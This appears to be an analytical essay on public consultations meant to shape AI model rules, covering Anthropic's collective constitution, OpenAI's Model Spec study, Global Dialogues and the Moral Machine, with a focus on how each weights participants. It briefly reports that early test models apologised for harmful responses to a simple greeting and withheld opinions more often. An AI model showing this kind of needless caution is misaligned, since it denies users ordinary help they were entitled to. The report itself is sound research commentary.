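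### What the public constitution contained

The 95 ideas became 75 clauses, which *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* later used as a test set. Many are hard to disagree with, such as instructions for the grader to choose the most respectful, friendly or worthwhile answer, or the least scary one. About half of the concepts also appear in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

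Most contentious rules were left out. The researchers had labelled eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial, and only one of the eight, a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 clauses. Lack of agreement across clusters excluded both the statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare.

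The constitution drawn from the public consultation also has no statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, although Anthropic's constitution has four clauses on harm or offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. The consultation was American, so those people had no vote in it.

Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. On half of the statements, the vote split 88–12 or more unevenly. But the researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a rule and disagree about what it requires. North and South might both want the model to be respectful, while each thinks its own customary condolence letter is the respectful one. If the constitution says only "respectful", the grader model chooses between the letters, and no vote determines how much each group counts in that choice.

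If a small group vetoes a rule it dislikes, the model still has to answer the questions that the rule would have covered. Its answers then depend on the other clauses and the rest of its training, so blocking the rule doesn't leave the model neutral. The group can't use its veto to change what the model already does.

### From clauses to a trained model

Before training, the researchers merged similar statements so that popular ideas wouldn't count several times. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for example, became four. Anthropic says in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its blog post about the experiment, that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. The researchers did not give more weight to clauses that people cared about more. If training uses each clause equally often, each guides about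 1.3% of the comparisons.

The weight given to harmlessness data in training mattered more than expected. The first models replied to "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses, because the training data contained too much material on harmlessness. Anthropic fixed this by reducing the weight of that material in the loss. The public had voted on the principles but had no say in how to balance harmlessness and helpfulness.

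The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions of a bias test, with a particularly large improvement for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

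On a test that compares a model's survey answers with those of Americans, the public model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, in line with its clauses on impartiality. If so, following the public's rules more closely can make a model resemble the public less. None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution.

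Both were research models. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic did so to a small extent in 2024, when it added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude 3's constitution, according to the model's published documentation.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

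OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies that OpenAI ran with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study that compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

About a third of the participants lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's population. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. If the rest were spread evenly over the other 18 countries, each country had about 37 people. Each of those countries would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points on an evenly split question, which is too large to detect most differences between countries.

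Participants ranked answers to prompts instead of voting on rules directly. Each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

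OpenAI describes no weighting by country or group. An average agreement of 80% could hide a large gap between groups, since 85% agreement in North and 35% in South would produce it if North made up 90% of the sample. If every ranking counted equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts had four times the influence of someone who reviewed five.

The company then looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that increased agreement with participants' rankings.

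The automated method has the same weakness as pooled training. Suppose the Spec favours answer B, and a proposed change would make it favour A. The change would pass because overall agreement would rise from 36% to 64%, even though agreement in South would fall from 90% to 10%. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research.

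OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. That is more than most consultations have achieved, but the study didn't measure whether a released model behaved differently as a result. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

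Larger samples are possible. Meta has held Community Forums on several topics, including one on AI that is the subject of Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. An earlier forum, on bullying in the metaverse, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. The average of nearly 200 people per country is enough to reduce each country's standard error to about 3.5 points.

### Global Dialogues

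The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are a series of online consultations about AI, held in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. In the first pilot, 1,200 participants from 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages. According to the organization's *2024 Annual Report*, the pilot cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional methods, such as in-person deliberative polls, which cost $1–2 million.

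The recruitment firm Prolific matches each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population, so if 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of participants do too. This gives people in different regions nearly equal weight, but not people within the same region. Where people are hard to reach, Prolific takes volunteers from any country in the region, first-come, first-served, so a country with many fast internet users can fill most of the region's places. *The Global Representativeness Index* found that correcting such imbalances afterwards sharply reduces the effective sample size of these surveys.

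Proportional recruitment also leaves small regions with very few participants. A region with 1% of the world's population would supply about ten. If an organiser then scored statements by the lowest approval in any region, as Remesh's formula would, those ten people could block any proposal. If 70% of the region agreed with a statement, the approval rate among the ten would have a standard error of about 14 points.

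The Dialogues supply evidence for other organisations to use rather than leading to a single decision. Companies and governments can submit questions or promise to consider the answers. The project and OpenAI also ran a competition to turn the data into benchmarks and visualisations. It attracted over 400 registrations from more than 30 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratizing AI*. None of these accounts identifies a change to a released model.

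### The Moral Machine

An earlier project, the Moral Machine, was an online game in which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Nobody controlled who took part, and most players were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

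The researchers pooled all the decisions to estimate worldwide preferences, so countries with more players counted for more. To compare countries, they averaged preferences within each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players, then sorted the countries into clusters, treating each country as one data point. A player from a country with 100 players therefore had 1,000 times as much influence on this analysis as one from a country with 100,000. This weighting is reasonable for describing differences between countries, but it would be hard to defend for making a decision for everyone.

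Critics have objected to using the results as policy, and reweighting the players would not resolve their objections. The game made players choose between people by characteristics such as age, sex and social status. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. Players strongly preferred to spare the young, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, but did not argue that they should be bound by it.

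### The implied weights compared

The table applies each method to North and South. It assumes that everyone takes part equally often and that South forms its own cluster.

| Consultation | What counts equally | One person in South counts as | What South can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, worldwide results | Each decision | 1 person in North | Tip a close result |
| Moral Machine, comparison of countries | Each country | 9 people in North | Appear as a separate country |
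| Collective Constitutional AI | Each cluster, if approval is equal | 9 people in North, or about 40 on the divisive rule | Block a rule with 28 people |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Apparently each ranking | 1 person in North | Tip a close result |
| Global Dialogues | Roughly each person, between regions | 1 person in North | Depends on who uses the data |

### What is a vote worth if the developer can ignore it?

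The weights in the table measure only participants' influence over a recommendation. In every consultation run for a developer, the developer decided which questions to ask and what to do about the answers. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could write their own rules, but OpenAI's participants responded to prompts the company had selected. A group whose main concern was missing from those prompts therefore had no influence on that issue, however heavily the group was weighted.

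A developer can also undo the weights by choosing which results to adopt. If South blocked a rule in a consultation and the developer adopted it anyway, South's veto would have no effect. A developer that accepts only the recommendations it already agrees with gives the most influence to participants who share its views. According to the instructions for Anthropic's experiment, participants would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, but almost all of the rules they chose went only into a research model.

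There are good reasons not to make such votes binding. OpenAI points out that its participants judged each prompt separately, without considering whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. A sample of 1,000 people can also miss those whom a rule would harm most, and a majority can vote for something that violates a minority's rights. Huang and colleagues defend their process partly because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. That is a fair standard for the vote, but it doesn't apply to what happens afterwards.

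A developer can make the final decision itself and still let people check how it used their answers. Anthropic published its votes, code and judgement calls, and OpenAI published its dataset and some of its reasons for rejecting proposals. Neither company committed in advance to adopting rules that reached a stated level of support. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not show participants its final proposals, so people in small groups could not say whether it had misunderstood them.
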